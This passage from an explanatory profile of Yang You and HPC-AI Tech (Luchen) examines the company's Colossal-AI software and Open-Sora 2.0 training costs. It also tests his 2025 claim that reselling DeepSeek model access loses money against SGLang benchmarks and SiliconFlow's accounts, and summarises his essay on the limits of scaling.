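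DeepSpeed always moved all of this data off the graphics chip, even when the chip had room to spare. Colossal-AI checks how much space is free and moves only what doesn't fit. It also writes new gradients over parameters it no longer needs for that step. With a 13-billion-parameter language model on eight chips, it ran 1.33 times as fast as DeepSpeed. This speedup is smaller than the 2.76-times figure, but it is probably a better guide for a user with one machine.

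### Open-Sora

In 2024 the company moved into video. Yang You expected video generation to need more optimisation of computing power than any other field, and thought efficiency would decide which products won. Open-Sora, named after OpenAI's video generator Sora, is a set of models whose code and weights anyone can download. *Open-Sora* (2024) describes a version that makes clips of up to 16 seconds at up to 720p.

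The company released Open-Sora 2.0 in March 2025 and said it had trained the model for $200,000. The model turns random noise into a video over many small steps. The company trained it in three stages on NVIDIA H200 chips, using Colossal-AI, with AdamW rather than LAMB as the optimiser. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025) breaks down the cost as follows.

| Stage | Video clips | Chips | Chip-days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
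| Text to video, 256 pixels | 70 million | 224 | 2,240 | $107,500 |
| Text and image to video, 256 pixels | 10 million | 192 | 384 | $18,400 |
| Text and image to video, 768 pixels | 5 million | 192 | 1,536 | $73,700 |

The total is 4,160 chip-days, or about 20 days of training. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the training would cost 4,160 × 24 × $2 = $199,680. At $3, it would cost about $300,000.

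Most of the saving came from avoiding high-resolution training. For a clip of about five seconds, training at 768 pixels is 40 times slower than at 256, because the model compares every part of the video with every other part. The team therefore used low-resolution clips to teach the model how things move, and high-resolution clips only at the end. It also found that a model adapts to high resolution more easily if it starts from a still image and only has to animate it.

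The other big saving came from Flux, an open image generator with 11 billion parameters. Open-Sora 2.0 started with Flux's weights, so it could already generate images before it was trained on video. The $200,000 doesn't include the cost of training Flux or the video-compression model that the company borrowed from Tencent's HunyuanVideo. It also leaves out trial runs, staff, and the work of collecting, filtering and captioning millions of clips. Nor does it cover the company's training of its own compression model, which made generation more than ten times faster but produced worse videos.

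$200,000 is a plausible price for repeating the final training run with the data and borrowed models already in hand, but it doesn't cover the full cost of developing Open-Sora 2.0. The company's claim to have spent 5 to 10 times less than the makers of comparable models is even weaker, because it had to estimate their costs from public information. A competitor that trained its own image generator would also have paid for that training, while Open-Sora used an existing generator for free.

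In a blind test run by HPC-AI Tech itself, ten professional evaluators compared Open-Sora 2.0 with leading models on 100 prompts. The company reported that Open-Sora 2.0 beat each of them on at least two of three criteria: visual quality, following the prompt, and motion. Open-Sora 2.0 usually starts from a first frame generated by Flux, so the look of its videos is partly due to Flux.

### Customers and cloud services

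By September 2024, the company's free software projects Colossal-AI and Open-Sora had together collected more than 60,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Stars are bookmarks, so they show that the software drew plenty of attention, but they are a poor measure of how many people use it or would pay for it.

In April 2022, You had 10 clients and wanted 1,000 within three years. In September 2024, HPC-AI Tech (2024) reported 50 "key clients", four of them Fortune 500 companies, and set a new target of 300 clients within three years. If both targets count the same kind of client, the company had lowered its target sharply.

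Yet 鉅亨網 reported early in 2025 that Luchen had 2,476 paying customers and more than 100,000 users across its cloud service and its video-making site, Video Ocean. By that count, You had passed his goal on time. The count is probably so much higher than 50 because it includes anyone who pays for video clips or a few hours of computing, not just businesses with large contracts. Revenue for 2024 was 77 million yuan (about $11 million), or roughly 31,000 yuan per paying customer if all of it came from them. The company expected 150 million yuan in 2025 and 300 million in 2026. All these figures appear to come from the company, so they are weaker evidence than audited accounts.

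The cloud service rents out graphics chips and software for training and running models on them. Yang You has compared it to the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi. He said it would let customers train or run a model two to five times faster for the same money, but 鉅亨網 reports no test to support this. Early in 2025, Luchen worked with Huawei to offer the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Luchen ended its DeepSeek service that March.

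By May 2026 HPC-AI Tech's website offered rented graphics chips, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a customer's own data), hosting, and model-as-a-service (paid access to models already running on a provider's machines). The company's cloud site still listed chip rental and model access in August. The models listed in May included GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and GPT-4o from OpenAI. Since other sellers can offer many of the same models, the company has to compete largely on price, and its profit depends on how much each token costs it to supply.

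## What he has argued about AI costs and the limits of scaling

In early 2025, Yang You argued that companies selling access to DeepSeek's models would lose money on every token. About a year later, he published an essay on whether more computing power still reliably produces stronger AI.

### The DeepSeek dispute

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 for anyone to download and run. Demand soon exceeded the capacity of its servers. On 6 February it stopped accepting new payments for its API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model, according to Gelonghui's *算力吃緊!DeepSeek已暫停API服務充值* (2025). Other companies rushed to offer the same model. By mid-February, more than 110 had adopted or adapted DeepSeek's models, according to TMTPost's *Tech Giants Incur Hefty Loss by Integrating DeepSeek...*.

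Luchen was among the first, and early that month it began selling access to R1 running on Huawei's Ascend 910B chips. It offered free trials and said the service performed as well as high-end graphics chips. Yang You told Chinese media that he had teamed up with Huawei to let more people build and deploy their own models and to take Chinese AI to the world, cnyes (鉅亨網) reported.

Yet he was soon warning that the business didn't pay. On social media he wrote that model-as-a-service (MaaS) might be China's least profitable business model in the short term, because companies were cutting prices so aggressively. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk gives his calculation:

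- A provider charges 16 yuan per million output tokens, DeepSeek's own price for R1.
- If it sells 100 billion output tokens a day, it earns 48 million yuan (about $6.6 million) a month.
- Producing that many tokens takes about 4,000 machines with NVIDIA H800 chips, which cost 450 million yuan a month.

The provider would therefore lose about 400 million yuan a month, and more users would mean bigger losses. You also ran the numbers for AMD chips and still found a loss of more than 200 million. (TMTPost printed all these sums ten times too large, but 100 billion tokens at 16 yuan per million come to 1.6 million yuan a day, or 48 million a month.)

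On 1 March, DeepSeek published figures for its own service that suggested the opposite. Assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, it put its daily cost at $87,072 and its theoretical daily revenue at $562,027, a profit of 545% of cost. Chen (2025) reported the figures for the Chinese news site Huanqiu in *DeepSeek再爆猛料!推理系统成本利润率惊人,影响多大?*. The same day, Luchen announced that it would end its DeepSeek API service in a week and refund unused balances. The notice gave no reason, but according to TechNode, insiders told Sina Tech that the service cost too much to run.

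Yang You argued that DeepSeek's calculation was no guide for other providers. He wrote that it described a system kept full by users of DeepSeek's own app and website, whereas a stable MaaS business needs five times as much computing power in reserve. He also criticized DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.58 million, arguing that it covered one experiment and that developing a leading model may take dozens. The point is sound, but it applies equally to his own company's $200,000 figure for Open-Sora 2.0, which leaves out trial runs.

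DeepSeek's supporters attacked Yang You online, and unwire.hk reports that he deleted his posts and publicly apologised. Yuan Jinhui, founder of the rival provider SiliconFlow, also disagreed with him, arguing that profit depends on how efficiently a company's engineers run the model.

### Which assumption produces the loss?

The number of tokens sold affects only the size of the loss. If the provider in Yang You's estimate sold a tenth as many tokens, it would need a tenth as many machines, and its costs would still be about nine times its revenue. To break even, it would have to raise its price from 16 to 150 yuan per million output tokens. Yang You left out income from input tokens, which DeepSeek priced at 4 yuan per million. If customers sent one input token for every output token, that would add only 25% to revenue.

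His machine costs were also fairly ordinary, at 112,500 yuan per machine per month. With the usual eight chips per machine, that is about $2.70 per chip-hour, roughly a third above DeepSeek's assumption.

Dividing 100 billion tokens a day among the 4,000 machines gives only about 290 tokens a second each. At the price and machine cost he used, each machine has to produce about 2,700 tokens a second to cover its cost.

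A test published two months after Luchen's withdrawal shows that a well-run system can go far above that. *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), by the SGLang Team, describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 is based on. The team, which develops SGLang, a free program for running language models, used 12 machines, each with eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

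| Case | Output tokens per second, per machine |
|---|---|
| You's estimate | 290 |
| Break-even at his price and cost | 2,700 |
| SGLang with ordinary tensor parallelism | about 4,300 |
| SGLang with the new method | 22,300 |

The new method works mainly by increasing the batch, the number of requests a chip handles together. Each time a chip produces a token, it must read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many requests. But DeepSeek's model is so large that its weights leave little memory for those requests. Each of its specialised layers contains 256 sub-networks, called experts. SGLang spread the experts over 72 chips, so each chip stored fewer of them and had room for batches four times as large. The team also used different machines for reading prompts and writing answers, because new prompts would otherwise keep interrupting answers in progress.

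If extra users fill larger batches, each machine produces more tokens for the same rent, which undermines You's claim that more users always mean bigger losses. He had made a similar case for large batches in training in his own research.

The SGLang figures make the economics look somewhat better than they are. They come from a benchmark at full load, and the H100 has faster links between chips than the H800, a version made for China. They also count only the machines that generate answers, not those that process prompts. The team's advertised cost of $0.20 per million output tokens has the same limitation, since it covers only eight chips at $2 an hour each. Even so, 22,300 is 77 times You's figure.

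Yang You may still have described his own company's position fairly. The SGLang team used software that DeepSeek had written and released, and published its results only in May, so providers did not have its method in February. According to cnyes, a Huawei cluster running the full R1 could serve nearly 200 users at once. If each user received 10 to 20 tokens a second, the whole cluster would produce about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens a second, while one machine in the SGLang test produced 22,300. His estimate is much less convincing as a claim about all providers, since DeepSeek was already running its models far more efficiently.

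### Paying for idle chips

You's point about reserve capacity is more convincing. Demand for an API varies through the day, so a provider that needs 100 machines at the busiest hour but only 20 on average still has to rent 100.

At night, when fewer people used its service, DeepSeek moved machines to research and training, so its $87,072 cost didn't include idle chips. A company that only resells access has no other use for its chips when demand falls.

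If he meant a reserve of five machines in total for every one in use, DeepSeek's daily cost rises to $435,360 and its profit falls from 545% of cost to 29%. If he meant five spare machines for every one in use, the profit is about 8%. Both results assume DeepSeek's theoretical revenue, which it calculated by applying R1's price to every token. However, DeepSeek also served V3, whose output cost half as much, and its app and website were free. With five times the machines, DeepSeek would have made a loss if it had collected less than about 77% of the theoretical revenue.

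### SiliconFlow's accounts

Yuan Jinhui's company, SiliconFlow, is the best available test of the dispute because it sells the kind of service Yang You said would lose money, and it rents most of its chips. It was reportedly the first company to sell DeepSeek's V3 and R1 on Chinese-made chips (Cheng, 2026, *Surging users, widening losses, and leased compute*). Sinovation Ventures has invested in both SiliconFlow and Luchen.

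On 30 June 2026 SiliconFlow applied to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which required it to publish its accounts. Its *Application Proof* reports a gross margin of −24% for 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, before research, marketing and administration. The figure combines two very different businesses.

| 2025 | Revenue (million yuan) | Direct cost (million yuan) | Gross margin |
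|---|---|---|---|
| Public cloud | 29.3 | 64.1 | −119.0% |
| Software on customers' own machines | 26.1 | 4.6 | +82.5% |
| Total | 55.3 | 68.6 | −24.0% |

Yang You was talking about the public cloud business. About half its revenue came from selling tokens and the rest from reserving machines for particular customers. SiliconFlow spent 2.19 yuan for every yuan this business earned, mostly on renting chips. The cloud business therefore did much worse than the overall margin of −24% suggests.

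Even that leaves out most of the free tokens. SiliconFlow gave vouchers to attract new users, and counted the computing for people who had never paid, another 54.2 million yuan, as marketing. Including it brings the cost of the cloud business to about four yuan for each yuan earned, though a company can stop giving away vouchers and would then only have to pay for the tokens it sells.

The filing also supports You's account of the cause. SiliconFlow attributes its overall gross loss to heavy spending on rented chips that it was not yet using fully. You's revenue assumption of 16 yuan per million output tokens looks generous. In December 2025, SiliconFlow processed 163.1 billion input and output tokens a day. Even if it had earned its entire year's cloud revenue in that month, it would have received less than 6 yuan per million tokens.

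But his estimate put costs at more than nine times revenue, while SiliconFlow's costs were a little over twice its revenue. Its cloud margin had also improved from −271.6% in 2024, which SiliconFlow attributes to larger scale, more tokens from each chip, and a wider mix of customers who kept the machines busy around the clock. The last two are efficiency gains, as its founder had argued in 2025. The company also says it chose to put growth ahead of profit, which explains some of the loss.

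One company's losses don't mean that every provider must lose money. Large cloud companies own many of their chips and have other work for them, and DeepSeek can spread its costs across research and sales. SiliconFlow itself plans to pay some suppliers a share of revenue instead of a fixed rent, which would reduce the cost of idle chips. Its other business earns a high margin because customers supply the computing power. An industry expert quoted under a pseudonym by TMTPost had predicted this in February 2025, saying that MaaS companies earned their money mainly from projects for businesses and little from API calls.

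In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the price of a million output tokens from V4-Pro, its larger model, from $0.87 to $3.96 at busy times and half that at other times. Rai (2026) reports in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* that DeepSeek wanted to encourage customers to move work to quieter hours. This pricing addresses the problem You identified, since customers who need the busiest hours pay more for the machines kept ready for them. It also gives resellers more room to charge a price that covers their costs.

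Yang You had limited his claim about model-as-a-service (MaaS) to the short term, and by May 2026 his company was again selling access to hosted models. His warning was right for a young provider that rented chips during a price war, but he greatly overstated how many machines the work required.

### The limits of scaling

You's essay *智能增长的瓶颈* (The Bottleneck of Intelligent Growth), from around the turn of 2026, is about training models, not selling access to them. The test he proposes is whether a developer that uses a thousand times as many FLOPs (single arithmetic operations) to train a model still reliably gets a much stronger one.

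He distinguishes this from making intelligence cheaper. A method that trains an equally good model with a tenth of the computing saves money but doesn't by itself show that a better model is possible. Much of You's own work, including LAMB and Colossal-AI, aims to make training faster or cheaper.

The distinction between cheaper and greater intelligence is useful, but the two goals overlap in practice. A developer that cuts training costs by 90% can train a model with the equivalent of ten times the computing on the same budget, which produces a more capable model as long as extra computing still helps.

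Whether adding computing power still helps is harder to measure. Researchers usually track pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Under the standard scaling laws, loss falls by a steady proportion each time computing is multiplied by a fixed amount. If each tenfold increase cut loss by 10%, a thousandfold increase would cut it by 27%, and the last 10% cut would take a hundred times as much extra computing as the first. Loss would keep falling, but further cuts would soon become very expensive.

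Yang You asked what extra computing achieves, and falling loss alone wouldn't settle that, because better training methods or data can lower loss too. If they caused most of the drop, a thousandfold increase in computing with the old methods might still be disappointing. A direct test would be to train the same design with very different amounts of computing and compare the models' abilities as well as their loss, since a model can become much better at predicting text without improving equally at everything else.
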